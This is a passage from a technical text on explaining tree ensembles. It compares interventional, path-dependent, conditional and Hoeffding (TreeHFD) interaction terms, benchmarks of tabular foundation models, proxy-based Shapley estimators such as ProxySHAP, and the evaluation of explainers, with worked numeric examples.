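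In a tree ensemble, most of the possible terms are zero because features that never share a path cannot interact. Wettenstein and colleagues prove this for path-dependent values. It also holds for interventional values, because knowing the value of a feature that a path never tests cannot change the leaf's average contribution. Each path in the employee model tests at most two features, so the model has no three-feature terms. This sparsity does not extend to conditional values, because dependence between features can create terms for combinations that the model never uses.

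### The pair term in the running example

For the usual row, with X1 below 0 and X2 above 0, the terms must add up to −0.740, the difference between the prediction and the mean. The averages from the earlier comparison of the two trees give these decompositions:

| Method | Main effect of X1 | Main effect of X2 | Pair term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional, either tree | −0.390 | −0.340 | −0.010 |
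| Path-dependent, tree A | −0.390 | −0.149 | −0.201 |
| Path-dependent, tree B | −0.174 | −0.340 | −0.226 |
| Conditional, either tree | −0.174 | −0.149 | −0.417 |

Tree A's cover changes only the average prediction when X2 alone is known, from 1.400 to 1.591. This moves 0.191 out of the main effect of X2 and into the pair term, so about 95% of the interaction reported for tree A at this row comes from the choice of average. Tree B's cover has the same effect on X1. XGBoost's built-in interaction values are path-dependent, so the library would report −0.201 for tree A and −0.226 for tree B.

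The interventional figure of −0.010 does not mean the function lacks an interaction. The interventional pair term is 0.390 where both features are below 0 and 0.330 where both are above 0, and these two regions contain 72% of the rows. The term's mean over the data is 0.252. A nonzero mean makes a pair term awkward to interpret, because part of the term is a constant that could have gone into $m_0$.

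Liu and colleagues found a similar discrepancy in a real model. They trained xgboost on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and extracted the pair term for age and family relationship. With FastPD, which computes interventional averages, the term slightly raised the score for husbands of prime working age and was near zero or slightly negative for wives of the same age. With averages weighted by cover, the term was zero for both, which would suggest that age affects a husband's and a wife's predicted income in the same way.

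### A stricter definition of an interaction

The Hoeffding decomposition, also called functional ANOVA, defines the terms differently. Bénard (2025), in *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm*, describes the condition that makes it unique when features are dependent. Each term must average zero over the data once one fixes any smaller set of its own features. A main effect must have mean zero, and a pair term must satisfy

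$$E[m_{12} \mid x_1] = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad E[m_{12} \mid x_2] = 0$$

This makes a pair term uncorrelated with every function of either feature alone, a property called hierarchical orthogonality. The main effects then contain everything a sum of single-feature functions can account for, and the pair term contains only the remainder.

The running example has four corners, so one can solve for its pair term directly. Its average must be zero in each row and each column of the two-by-two table. Multiplying the pair term by the share of data in each corner must therefore give the same amount $c$ everywhere, with a plus sign where both features have the same sign and a minus sign elsewhere. Moving X1 above 0 adds 1 when X2 is above 0 and nothing when it is below, so the pair term must account for a difference of 1:

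$$c\left(\frac{1}{0.33} + \frac{1}{0.01} + \frac{1}{0.27} + \frac{1}{0.39}\right) = 1, \qquad c = 0.00915$$

Dividing $c$ by each corner's share gives the pair terms, and subtracting them from the function leaves the main effects:

| X1 | X2 | Share of rows | Main effect of X1 | Main effect of X2 | Pair term | Interventional pair term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0 | below 0 | 0.33 | −0.377 | 0.639 | 0.028 | 0.390 |
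| above 0 | below 0 | 0.01 | 0.566 | 0.639 | −0.915 | −0.270 |
| below 0 | above 0 | 0.27 | −0.377 | −0.329 | −0.034 | −0.010 |
| above 0 | above 0 | 0.39 | 0.566 | −0.329 | 0.023 | 0.330 |

The sum of the constant and the two main effects is within 0.034 of the prediction for 99% of the rows. Nearly all the interaction is in the corner with the other 1%. The pair term accounts for 4.5% of the function's variance, compared with the earlier H² values of 0.15 from interventional averages and 0.26 from cover. If that corner had no rows, the Hoeffding pair term would be zero in the other three corners, because two main effects can always reproduce three corners exactly.

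### TreeHFD

Estimating this decomposition is hard in general because its conditions involve the joint distribution of the features. Bénard's algorithm, TreeHFD, avoids the problem by working on one tree at a time. It cuts each feature's range at every threshold the tree applies to that feature. Crossing the intervals of several features produces a grid that is usually finer than the tree's leaves. Both trees in the running example produce the same four cells, even though tree A has only three leaves.

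Each term is constant within a cell, so there are finitely many values to estimate. TreeHFD estimates them from a sample of data by minimising the squared difference between the tree's output and the sum of the terms, plus a penalty on any term whose average over a slice of the grid is not zero. This is a sparse least-squares problem, which the algorithm solves for each tree before adding up the results.

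The algorithm considers only sets of features that share a path, and by default stops at pairs. Its running time grows linearly with the number of rows but exponentially with depth when there are many features, so Bénard suggests pruning deep forests first. Empty cells take the value of the largest neighbouring cell that contains data.

With the usual 100 rows, TreeHFD would return the terms in the table above for both trees. Other pairs of equivalent models could get different terms, because an extra split refines the grid even if it leaves the predictions unchanged, and the conditions on the smaller slices could shift the terms. The exact Hoeffding decomposition depends only on the function and the data distribution, so TreeHFD is implementation invariant only to the extent that its grid approximates that distribution well.

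### How TreeHFD compares with TreeSHAP

Bénard tested both methods on a simulated outcome with known decompositions. Six normally distributed features had pairwise correlations of 0.5, and the outcome was $\sin(2\pi x_1) + x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$ plus noise. Bénard fitted xgboost models with 100 trees to 5,000 rows ten times and measured the mean squared error of each estimated term. The comparison also included glex, an R package that estimates the interventional decomposition from the trees.

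| Method | Target decomposition | Main effect of $x_1$ | Main effect of $x_2$ | $x_1$–$x_2$ pair | $x_3$–$x_4$ pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TreeHFD | Hoeffding | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| TreeSHAP | Hoeffding | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| TreeSHAP | Interventional | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| TreeSHAP | Conditional | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| glex | Interventional | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

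TreeHFD and glex each came close to their own targets, but path-dependent TreeSHAP did not come close to any target, even with more data. As the number of rows increased from 1,000 to 10,000, its total error against the Hoeffding terms stayed between 1.2 and 1.3, while TreeHFD's fell from 0.55 to 0.14.

In these results, TreeSHAP was mostly closer to the Hoeffding terms than to the interventional or conditional ones, which researchers usually regard as its targets. Bénard finds this surprising and takes it as evidence of a strong connection between TreeSHAP and the Hoeffding decomposition, but gives no theoretical explanation. The connection seems to depend on the data. The main effect of $x_2$ is an exception, and so is the running example, where the mean squared gap between the path-dependent pair terms and the Hoeffding ones is 0.060 for both trees, while the gap to the interventional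 ones is 0.024 and 0.028.

On nine public data sets, TreeHFD's main effects and pair terms left between 0.1% and 3% of the variance of the xgboost predictions unexplained. To check whether the terms were properly separated, Bénard computed the correlations between each sizeable pair term and the main effects of its two variables. The largest correlation in each data set was at most 0.07 for TreeHFD and between 0.13 and 0.90 for TreeSHAP.

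In the California housing data, the interaction between longitude and latitude accounted for 16% of the variance in predictions under TreeSHAP and 4% under TreeHFD. TreeHFD's main effect of longitude showed a clear peak in prices at the San Francisco Bay Area, which was barely visible in TreeSHAP's. Separate functions of longitude and latitude could therefore account for most of the interaction that TreeSHAP reported.

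Bénard also criticises TreeSHAP's main effects as noisy. In the housing data, the variance of a feature's main effect among rows with nearly the same value of that feature averaged 5% of the effect's total variance, against 0.07% for TreeHFD. The matrix format probably explains much of this. A path-dependent main effect, $v(\{i\}) - v(\varnothing)$, depends only on feature $i$, but xgboost's default trees are six levels deep, so the matrix's diagonal also includes parts of the higher-order terms. Computing the main effects directly would remove that noise without changing how the averages use cover.

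### The same decomposition from predictions alone

A model-agnostic explainer can also estimate the Hoeffding terms. In *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) extend the division by each corner's share to continuous features. They build each term from polynomials divided by the density of the features involved, and prove that sums of these functions can represent any Hoeffding term if the density is never close to zero. Their explainer estimates the densities from data and fits the coefficients to the model's predictions by least squares.

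Ferrere and colleagues' estimator reproduced between 85% and 92% of the variance in the predictions of xgboost models on six data sets, using main effects and, for four of them, pairwise interactions. It left 14% of the variance unexplained on the California housing data and 8% on bicycle rentals, compared with 1% and 3% for TreeHFD. The comparison is rough because the two studies trained separate models, and Ferrere and colleagues present their estimator only as a proof of concept. Still, a gap in this direction makes sense because TreeHFD uses the locations of the jumps in the trees' predictions, while a short sum of smooth functions has to approximate them.

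### Which decomposition is right when features are dependent?

With independent features, the interventional, conditional and Hoeffding decompositions coincide. With dependent features, researchers disagree about which one to use. Liu and colleagues, like Janzing and colleagues, prefer the interventional terms. Bénard objects that these terms rely on regions with almost no data, and rejects conditional terms because they credit features the model ignores. TreeHFD does not credit such features, and Bénard proves that for any single tree it leaves out exactly the same features as the interventional decomposition.

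The nearly empty corner of the running example supports Bénard's objection. Suppose again that tree B had learned an output of 4 there from its one training row. The interventional main effect of X1, measured as the step from below 0 to above 0, would double from 0.66 to 1.33, while the Hoeffding step would rise only from 0.94 to 1.06. Liu and colleagues, though, hold that the model's behaviour in such regions can be of interest.

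A drawback of the Hoeffding terms is that they change with the correlation between features even if the model doesn't. In Bénard's simulation, $x_3$ enters only through the product $x_3x_4$. Averaging this product over $x_4$ gives zero at every value of $x_3$, so changing $x_3$ alone has no average effect. But the Hoeffding main effect of $x_3$ is $0.4(x_3^2 - 1)$, or 1.2 at $x_3 = 2$. It would be zero without the correlation, which makes part of the product predictable from $x_3$.

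Hoeffding terms can also mislead about unusual individuals. For an applicant in the sparse corner, the Hoeffding terms are two large positive main effects and a pair term of −0.915, although the model's output is exactly the same as it would be if X1 were below 0. The interventional terms for the same applicant are 0.270, 0.290 and −0.270, which are easier to explain in a notice.

Hoeffding terms are the better guide to whether a model's scores for the people it is actually used on require a combination of features, because they include an interaction only when main effects cannot account for those scores. Interventional terms are better for describing what would happen if an input changed. Path-dependent pair terms serve neither purpose when features are dependent, so glex or TreeHFD is a better choice than xgboost's built-in option for computing interactions from an xgboost model.

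## Fitting trees to explain models that are not trees

TreeSHAP, FastPD and TreeHFD use the splits and leaves of trees, which a neural network doesn't have. One can still use these tools by fitting a tree ensemble, called a proxy model, to the network's outputs and explaining the ensemble instead. The explanation describes the network only to the extent that the ensemble's outputs match the network's.

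### Boosted trees against tabular foundation models

For tabular data, this was long a minor concern. *TabFM* (Kong, Louidor Ilan and colleagues, 2026) reports that benchmarks consistently showed boosted trees beating neural networks trained on the same table. Tabular foundation models have changed that. These are large networks trained in advance, often on synthetic tables. They read the labelled rows of a new table as context and predict the outcomes of further rows in one pass, with no training on that table. TabPFN is an early and well-known example.

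The usual yardstick is TabArena, a public benchmark of 51 data sets with up to 100,000 rows each, which its maintainers selected from 1,053 candidates, as *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes. Kong and colleagues compared 67 methods and settings on it, including tuned tree ensembles. They report Elo ratings, the system used in chess, with a default random forest fixed at 1,000:

| Method | Kind | Classification | Regression |
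|---|---|---|---|
| TabFM | foundation model | 1,769 | 2,055 |
| AutoGluon 1.5 | automated mix of models | 1,670 | 1,851 |
| TabPFN-3 | foundation model | 1,642 | 1,867 |
| TabICLv2 | foundation model | 1,586 | 1,724 |
| RealMLP, tuned | ordinary neural network | 1,437 | 1,623 |

Neither of their two lists of 12 leading methods includes a boosted-tree model on its own. The developers were testing their own model, but other results are consistent with theirs. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, which copied the official leaderboard in June 2026, puts the best boosted-tree model about 250 points behind the leader on the 36 smaller data sets, or odds of roughly four to one in the leader's favor. *FTFM* (2026), which introduces another foundation model, ranks that model among the top three of 72 methods on the classification data. It also finds that part of these models' reported performance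 comes from averaging several predictions.

Kalelioğlu's *Tabular Models Benchmark*, updated in October 2026, ranks XGBoost, CatBoost and LightGBM below every foundation model on 19 data sets. It also ranks XGBoost below logistic regression, which suggests that XGBoost's settings were poor.

Trees still lead on some kinds of data. *Beyond IID* (2026) tested three open foundation models and eight conventional methods on 142 data sets. The foundation models dominated on small tables. Tree ensembles and conventional neural networks did better on tables with more than 100,000 rows and on grouped data, where a model must predict for unseen entities, such as a new hospital. The study predates TabFM and did not include TabPFN-3, so the gap may have narrowed. *When trees still beat tabular foundation models* reports an overall win rate of about 83% for the newest foundation models on a separate benchmark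 of 189 classification tasks.

Boosted trees may therefore still give the best predictions for a lender with millions of past loans, but probably not for a hospital with 5,000 patient records. If the hospital chooses the most accurate model, it will probably have no trees to inspect.

### Two things a proxy can imitate

The older design trains a tree ensemble as the proxy, using the original inputs to predict the network's outputs on a set of rows, and then applies TreeSHAP to the ensemble. Wettenstein and colleagues cite several recent uses of this design. Zhou and colleagues instead use a single shallow tree with a small additive model in each leaf.

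This design takes little compute, because one proxy serves every prediction and the network has to run only once per row. But the proxy learns from real rows, whereas interventional Shapley values depend on made-up ones. Suppose a network computes the version of the running example in which the output is 4 in the corner with X1 above 0 and X2 below 0. A proxy with a minimum of two rows per leaf could have the shape of tree A, with an output of 2.09 wherever X2 is below 0. It matches the network to within 0.06 on 99 of the 100 rows. For a row with both features above 0, however, the proxy's interventional attributions are 0.435 for X1 and −0.195 for X2, while the network's are 0.760 and −0.520. The error comes from the corner, which holds one real row but many of the made-up ones.

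The newer design trains the proxy on a table in which each row represents a subset $S$ of features. The table has one column per feature, with 1 for known and 0 for unknown, and the outcome is the model's average prediction $v(S)$. The proxy therefore learns from the quantities that enter the Shapley formula, including those that depend on the corner. However, explaining each prediction requires a new proxy and a new round of queries to the model.

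### Correcting the proxy's error

A proxy with a few hundred leaves will not reproduce every $v(S)$. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, introduced a correction called RegressionMSR. Because Shapley values are additive, one can explain the proxy and its error separately and add the results. If $\hat v$ is the proxy, then

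$$\varphi(v) = \varphi(\hat v) + \varphi(v - \hat v)$$

The first part is the proxy's own Shapley values, which a tree algorithm computes exactly. The second is the Shapley values of the residual, the error that the proxy leaves on each subset. One estimates these from the $m$ subsets already queried:

$$\varphi_i(v-\hat v) \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{T} \bigl[v(T)-\hat v(T)\bigr]\frac{w_i(T)}{P(T)}$$

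Here $w_i(T)$ is the weight of subset $T$ in the exact formula for feature $i$, with a minus sign if $T$ lacks that feature, and $P(T)$ is the probability of drawing $T$. The estimator is called "maximum sample reuse" (MSR) because every queried subset contributes to every feature's estimate. It is very noisy when applied directly to $v$ because its variance depends on the squared outputs of $v$. Applying it to the residual instead makes the variance depend on the proxy's squared errors, which are much smaller if the proxy fits well.

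Witter and colleagues tested the method on eight data sets with 40 queries per feature. Its average error was 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's and 3.4 times lower than that of Leverage SHAP, a version of KernelSHAP with better sampling. The improvement over KernelSHAP ranged from a factor of about 390 on health survey data to almost none on real-estate prices. KernelSHAP was better with very few queries, presumably because boosted trees need more examples than linear regression. For the larger data sets, the model being explained was itself a random forest, which favours a tree proxy.

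Using the same subsets to fit the proxy and to correct it introduces a bias. Boosted trees fit their training examples more closely than other examples, so the residuals on those subsets are too small and the correction is too weak. Witter and colleagues remove the bias by cross-fitting. They divide the subsets into ten parts, train a proxy on nine, correct it on the tenth, and average the results over all ten choices. With tree proxies, cross-fitting was more accurate in 90 of 112 comparisons. The error without cross-fitting was typically 1.8 times as large, but cross-fitting took 2.6 to 9.9 times as long.

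### ProxySHAP

RegressionMSR returns one number per feature. Estimating interactions from predictions alone is harder, and earlier methods each had a serious weakness:

- SHAP-IQ applies the MSR estimator to interactions of any order. It is quick to compute but noisy, because it works on the raw outputs.
- KernelSHAP-IQ adds interaction terms to KernelSHAP's regression. It is accurate with enough queries, but 60 features already have 1,770 pairs to fit.
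- ProxySPEX fits boosted trees to the queried subsets, as RegressionMSR does. It then rewrites the trees as a sum of Fourier terms, each of which changes sign according to whether an odd or even number of certain features is present. A tree of depth $d$ can produce up to about $4^d$ terms, so the method keeps only the largest ones, enough to cover 95% of their total squared size.

ProxySHAP, which Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, introduced in May 2026, reads the interactions directly from the leaves and can then correct them. It has five steps:

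1. Sample subsets of features, giving each subset size the same chance.
2. Query the model for each subset. For tabular data with more than 25 features, Thies and colleagues replaced the unknown features with values from 50 background rows and averaged the predictions.
3. Fit xgboost to the table of zeros and ones, with the averages as the outcome.
4. Compute the proxy's interactions exactly from its leaves.
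5. Subtract the proxy's output from the model's on every queried subset, estimate the interactions of this residual with MSR, and add them to the result of step 4.

#### The leaf formula

Every test in the proxy asks whether some feature is known. A subset reaches leaf $j$ if it contains all the features in a set $R_j$ and none of those in a set $L_j$. The Shapley interaction of the features in $S$ is then

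$$\varphi_S(\hat v) = \sum_{j:\; S \subseteq L_j \cup R_j} c_j\,(-1)^{u}\,\frac{a!\;b!}{(a+b+1)!}$$

where $c_j$ is the leaf's value and $u$ is the number of features in $S$ that must be unknown to reach the leaf. Among the other features on the path, $a$ must be known and $b$ must be unknown. For a single feature, this is interventional TreeSHAP with one background row, in which every feature is "unknown". For a pair, it gives the same quantity as a SHAP interaction value. The result depends only on the proxy's outputs, not on the order of its tests.

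In the running example, the usual row has X1 below 0 and X2 above 0, and there are four subsets to query. A tree limited to three leaves would first test whether X1 is known, because that leaves a smaller squared error than testing X2 first. It would then test whether X2 is known in the branch where X1 is known.

| | Neither known | X1 known | X2 known | Both known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's average | 1.740 | 1.350 | 1.400 | 1 |
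| Proxy | 1.570 | 1.350 | 1.570 | 1 |
| Residual | 0.170 | 0 | −0.170 | 0 |

Two leaves have paths that test both features. The leaf of 1.350 requires X2 to be unknown, so it contributes −1.350 to the pair, and the leaf of 1 contributes 1. The proxy's interaction is therefore −0.350. Applying the formula to single features, and the exact definitions to the residual, gives the rest:

| | X1 | X2 | Interaction |
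|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | −0.395 | −0.175 | −0.350 |
| Residual | 0 | −0.170 | 0.340 |
| Sum | −0.395 | −0.345 | −0.010 |

The sums are the model's true interventional values. The proxy alone accounts for 79% of the variance across the four subsets. It gets X1 right and gives X2 about half of its true attribution, but it overstates the interaction 35-fold. Interactions are differences of differences, so errors that are small relative to the outputs can be larger than the interaction itself.

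### Results on 54 data sets

Thies and colleagues tested ProxySHAP on 46 tabular data sets, six image or text tasks and two collections of molecules. They explained 30 predictions in each and measured the squared error relative to the size of the true interactions. When there were no more than 25 features, they could compute the true interactions by querying every subset of features.

Previously, ProxySPEX was the most accurate method with few queries, and KernelSHAP-IQ was the most accurate with many. ProxySHAP had lower errors than both on most data sets, often by several orders of magnitude. The main exception was pairwise interactions on tables with 33 to 36 features, where KernelSHAP-IQ sometimes had lower errors given enough queries. A linear proxy with interaction terms also beat the tree proxy on some data sets, though it becomes impractical with many features.

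ProxySHAP and ProxySPEX used the same kind of xgboost proxy in the comparison, so the difference between them comes from what they do with the trees. As ProxySPEX keeps more of its Fourier terms, its results approach those of ProxySHAP, which suggests that discarding terms causes much of its error. On an insurance data set with 85 features, even a threshold of 99.9% discarded more than 48% of the terms and improved the results little.

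Reading interactions from the leaves was also between 2 and more than 10,000 times as fast as going through Fourier terms, except for three-feature interactions in very shallow trees. The speedup applies only to the extraction step. If each query takes a tenth of a second, 2,048 queries take over three minutes, so the time spent on the trees matters much less.

A tree proxy may do well because the models it imitates are often trees. In 24 of the 54 data sets, the model was xgboost or LightGBM. Thies and colleagues acknowledge this concern and point out that the advantage held on the other data sets, 22 of which used TabPFN. But they used TabPFN only on tables with up to 25 features, and every table with more features had a boosted-tree model. The evidence for larger non-tree models comes from molecules, artificial functions and CLIP, a network that scores how well a text matches an image.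 It is therefore still unclear how well the method explains a foundation model on a table with 60 columns.

The proxy's accuracy also depends on its settings. On tables with more than 1,000 features, 2,000 trees of depth three were much more accurate than xgboost's default of 100 trees of depth six.

### Why the correction can make interactions worse

Adding an estimate of the residual removes the proxy's bias but adds sampling noise. This is usually worthwhile for single features, but for interactions the noise grows quickly with the number of features.

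The weights are the reason. With 20 features, the subset that contains only one particular pair comes up on average once in 3,990 draws, so 2,000 independent draws would include such a subset for only about 40% of the pairs. It has a large weight in the exact formula for that pair, so the estimator multiplies the subset's residual by 210 when it appears. The corresponding multiplier is 21 for a single feature and 1,330 for a triple.

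Thies and colleagues prove that the variance is at most proportional to $\log n$ for single features, and to $n^{k-1}$ for interactions of $k$ features. Their proof also gives exact factors for a constant residual. To get the variance, one multiplies these factors by the squared residual and divides by the number of queried subsets:

| Number of features | Single features | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|
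| 20 | 7.6 | 58 | 395 |
| 50 | 9.2 | 121 | 1,663 |

With 50 features, 10,000 subsets and a residual of 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.003 for a single feature and 0.041 for a triple. An error of 0.041 could obscure a three-way interaction, since such interactions are often small. The correction also loses the sparsity of the trees, because it gives nearly every combination of features a nonzero value, even when the features never share a path.

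The experiments fit this account. On the 32 tables from TabArena, the correction greatly reduced the error of pairwise interactions as the number of queries grew, and it could still help with 90 features given enough queries. For three-way interactions, it increased the error on tables with more than 30 features, even with many queries. For CLIP, with 60 to 72 image and text pieces, it made the calculation take about ten times as long without improving the explanation. Thies and colleagues therefore advise using the correction mainly below 30 features. Above that, they recommend it only if the number of queries is far larger than $n^{k-1}$, which in medium-sized problems meant more than 10,000.

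Like the simpler version of RegressionMSR, ProxySHAP fits and corrects the proxy on the same subsets, so the variance formula does not strictly apply to it. Thies and colleagues found that using separate subsets for fitting and correcting made the interaction estimates less accurate. This is not evidence against cross-fitting, which uses every subset for both purposes in turn. Given the results for single features, cross-fitting seems worth trying for pairs.

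### Exact for the proxy, approximate for the model

Without the correction, ProxySHAP computes interactions that are exact for the proxy but only approximate for the model. More precise arithmetic on the leaves cannot remove this error. With the correction, ProxySHAP would return the model's exact values if it queried every subset, but it gives an estimate when it queries only a sample.

Someone using a proxy can measure its error by comparing its outputs with the model's on extra subsets, or by adding up the attributions. In the running example, the proxy's attributions sum to −0.570 instead of −0.740, an error of 0.170. Neither check is enough for interactions, as the 35-fold error above shows. A more direct test is to repeat the procedure with new subsets and see whether the leading interactions stay the same, although this will not detect an error that every proxy shares.

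For data with 19 columns, like the employee data, using 2,000 subsets with 100 background rows each takes 200,000 predictions per explained row, while the exact calculation takes 52 million. Making 200,000 predictions per row is practical for a few disputed decisions, but slow for a whole loan book if each prediction needs a pass through a large network.

A lender could also use the proxy itself to make decisions. *Pocket Foundation Models* (2026) distils tabular foundation models into boosted trees that run on ordinary processors, by training the trees to imitate the larger models' predictions. TreeSHAP would then explain the model that makes the decisions, and any disagreement with the original network would reduce the accuracy of the predictions but not the fidelity of the explanations.

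## Tests that run both kinds of explainer on the same data

TreeSHAP can compute exact Shapley values for a tree ensemble without a proxy model, and these values can be used to judge sampled, model-agnostic explanations. However, most published comparisons run explainers that compute different quantities, so it is hard to tell whether using the tree structure affected the results.

### KernelSHAP against exact values

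Interventional TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP should agree if they use the same background data. *Explaining Tree Models with Interventional Feature Perturbation Tree SHAP*, a tutorial for the open-source Python library Alibi, tests this on an xgboost model that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Both methods explained the model's predictions for the same 100 people, using the same 200 background rows. KernelSHAP ran five times at each of six settings, from 50 to 10,000 sampled subsets of features, and its attributions approached TreeSHAP's exact ones as the number of subsets grew.

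Two aspects of the design favor KernelSHAP. The tutorial averages the five runs before measuring the error, which cancels much of the scatter in a single run. The data also have only 12 features, so there are 4,094 subsets besides the empty and full ones. The two largest settings exceed that number, so KernelSHAP could evaluate every subset instead of estimating from a sample. With the 19 columns of the employee data, 10,000 subsets would cover only 2% of the total. In simulations by Lundberg and colleagues, the number of samples had to grow in proportion to the number of features to keep the scatter constant.

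A single KernelSHAP run with 1,000 subsets per person, which takes 200,000 predictions each, gives a better idea of the error in ordinary use. Over 500 people, the largest gap between a KernelSHAP attribution and its TreeSHAP counterpart was 0.146 in log-odds, enough to move a probability from 0.50 to 0.54. Both methods ranked the features in the same order of overall importance.

Some of that gap may come from the tree explainer. KernelSHAP's attributions always add up to the prediction minus the mean, but TreeSHAP's missed that total for two of the 500 people, by at least 0.34 for one and 0.08 for the other. Alibi mentions open bug reports about the problem. Code for an exact algorithm can still have bugs, and here a model-agnostic explainer is a useful check on a tree-specific one.

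### A benchmark with 21 measures

In 2019, Lundberg and colleagues ran a much broader comparison to support TreeExplainer, their implementation of TreeSHAP. They compared eight explanation methods on three types of tree model and three data sets. One data set was the kidney disease data. The other two were simulations with 60 features, which were independent in one simulation and in tightly correlated groups in the other. They scored the methods on 21 measures for the kidney data and 13 for the simulations. TreeExplainer performed best overall on each data set.

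Three of the measures reward properties that TreeExplainer has by design: short running time, attributions that add up to the prediction, and a guarantee that a feature's attribution never falls when the model comes to depend more on that feature. Lundberg and colleagues scored the guarantee from theory rather than by experiment.

The other 18 measures hide some features and record how the model's output or accuracy changes. "Keep positive", for example, keeps the features that raise the prediction most according to the explanation, hides the rest, and gives a better score the higher the prediction stays. Other tests remove the top features instead of keeping them, rank features by their negative or absolute effects, or do both. Each of these six tests has three versions, which replace a hidden feature with its mean, with values from random training rows, or with a value inferred from the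 remaining features.

The published chart rescales each measure so that the best method gets the top colour and the worst gets the bottom one, which means it shows which method scored best but not by how much.

Two smaller experiments accompanied the benchmark. The first repeated the fever-and-cough test on 12 predictions, and people's answers again agreed more closely with Shapley values than with Saabas attributions. Since the models had only three inputs, the model-agnostic Shapley methods were as accurate as TreeExplainer, so this result supports Shapley values in general rather than TreeExplainer in particular.

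The second experiment compared overall feature rankings on simulated data with 200 features. Averaged SHAP values recovered more of the features that truly mattered than either gain or permutation importance, both for single trees and for ensembles of ten. The simulations included strong three-way interactions, which Lundberg and colleagues say permutation importance misses. They suggest that gain did worse because a feature's gain can fall when the model depends on it more. The experiment tested how well each ranking identified the features that generated the data, not how accurately it described the fitted model.

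### Do these measures favour explainers that hide features the same way?

A measure that hides features has to fill in their values, and so does an explainer. An explainer that fills them in the same way as the measure has an advantage on that measure.

A small example shows the effect. Suppose a model adds 1 to a score if feature A is present and 0.3 if feature B is present. A and B are independent, and each is present in half the rows. A third column, C, is an exact copy of A that the model never uses. For a row with all three present, the interventional attributions are 0.50 for A, 0.15 for B and 0 for C. The conditional ones are 0.25, 0.15 and 0.25. A test then hides the two features that each explanation ranks highest and measures how far the score falls:

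| Explanation | Features hidden | Fall with random values | Fall with inferred values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | A and B | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Conditional | A and C | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A larger fall counts as a better score. For the same model, the interventional explanation scores better if the test replaces hidden values with random draws, but the conditional explanation scores better if the test infers them from the remaining features, because the test then recovers A from its copy.

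*Explaining by Removing* (2020) demonstrates the same reversal on a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. The experiment removed the most important pixels first and measured the network's average loss, so higher numbers are better. These are the results for Shapley values:

| How the explainer hid pixels | Test fills in zeros | Test uses a surrogate model |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 10.29 | 0.47 |
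| Values from random images | 6.80 | 1.45 |
| Surrogate model | 4.44 | 3.15 |

The surrogate is a second network, trained to match the first one's predictions when pixels are missing. Each explainer ranks first when the test uses the same method it does, and the explainer that fills in zeros falls from first to last when the test uses a different method.

The effect is probably smaller for tables than for images, where neighbouring pixels carry nearly the same information. *Explaining by Removing* also explained a LightGBM model's predictions for 256 people in the census data. Replacing values with ones from random rows gave explanations fairly similar to those from a surrogate, while replacing them with means gave very different ones. Six of the 18 measures in the 2019 benchmark replace values with means.

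The objection is sound, but it does not fully explain TreeExplainer's lead. As a group, the 18 measures favour explainers that define importance by hiding features, which puts gain at a disadvantage. By default, TreeExplainer uses path-dependent averages, which none of the three ways of filling in hidden features reproduces. KernelSHAP fills them in with values from background rows, as the random-row measures do, so those measures should favour KernelSHAP if they favour either method. TreeExplainer's lead over KernelSHAP could come from KernelSHAP's sampling error or from the different averages, and the benchmark cannot separate the two.

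### Rebuilding the model from its explanation

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, propose a test that does not hide any features from the model. They average each feature's attributions within 20 ranges of its value to get a curve, then add the curves of all the features to predict the model's output on new rows. The score is the share of the output's variance that this sum reproduces. Partial dependence and ALE already produce curves, so they need no averaging.

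Across 13 real data sets and four kinds of model, SHAP scored 0.798, ALE 0.713, partial dependence 0.702 and LIME 0.540. Shuffling the heights of each curve pushed every score below zero, so the test responds to what the explanations contain. SHAP's lead depends on correlated features. On simulated data with independent features, it scored 0.005 below partial dependence, which is the best possible sum of curves in that case. Selbæk and Hammer also deliberately damaged explanations and checked which established measures detected it. Two measures that reward short, concentrated explanations scored the damaged versions as better, and infidelity failed to detect shuffled curves.

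The two versions of TreeSHAP scored almost the same. With each curve rescaled to fit as well as possible, the interventional version scored 0.814 for gradient boosting and the path-dependent version 0.813. For random forests, the scores were 0.857 and 0.859, respectively.

The test can miss differences on individual rows because it averages attributions over many of them. In the running example, interventional values would score 0.895 without rescaling, and path-dependent values would score 0.851 for tree A and 0.841 for tree B. With rescaling, all three would score 0.955. Yet trees A and B rank the two features in opposite orders for 27% of the rows. The result of Selbæk and Hammer is reassuring for someone who plots a feature's average effect, but it is little help in judging the reasons in a single refusal notice.

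### Noise, correlation and feature type

Ayad and colleagues compared four model-agnostic explainers (KernelSHAP, another sampling version of SHAP, LIME and a second method that fits a simple local model) with two tree-specific ones (TreeSHAP and Tree Interpreter, which computes Saabas attributions). They generated 24 data sets with two features, varying their correlation from 0 to 1 and flipping none, a quarter or half of the labels. The outcome depended either on X1 alone or on both features through an exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds.

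Noise affected Tree Interpreter the most. LIME and the other local method were the least sensitive to noise and correlation, but they gave both features similar credit even when only X1 mattered. In the exclusive-or data, correlation made the SHAP methods give X2 more credit and made that credit less stable.

The explainers did not divide neatly into tree-specific and model-agnostic groups. On the exclusive-or data, the average distance from the other methods' explanations was 0.21 for KernelSHAP, 0.24 for TreeSHAP, 0.26 for Tree Interpreter, 0.28 for LIME and 0.32 for the other local method. TreeSHAP's average was closer to KernelSHAP's than LIME's was, presumably because TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both estimate Shapley values.

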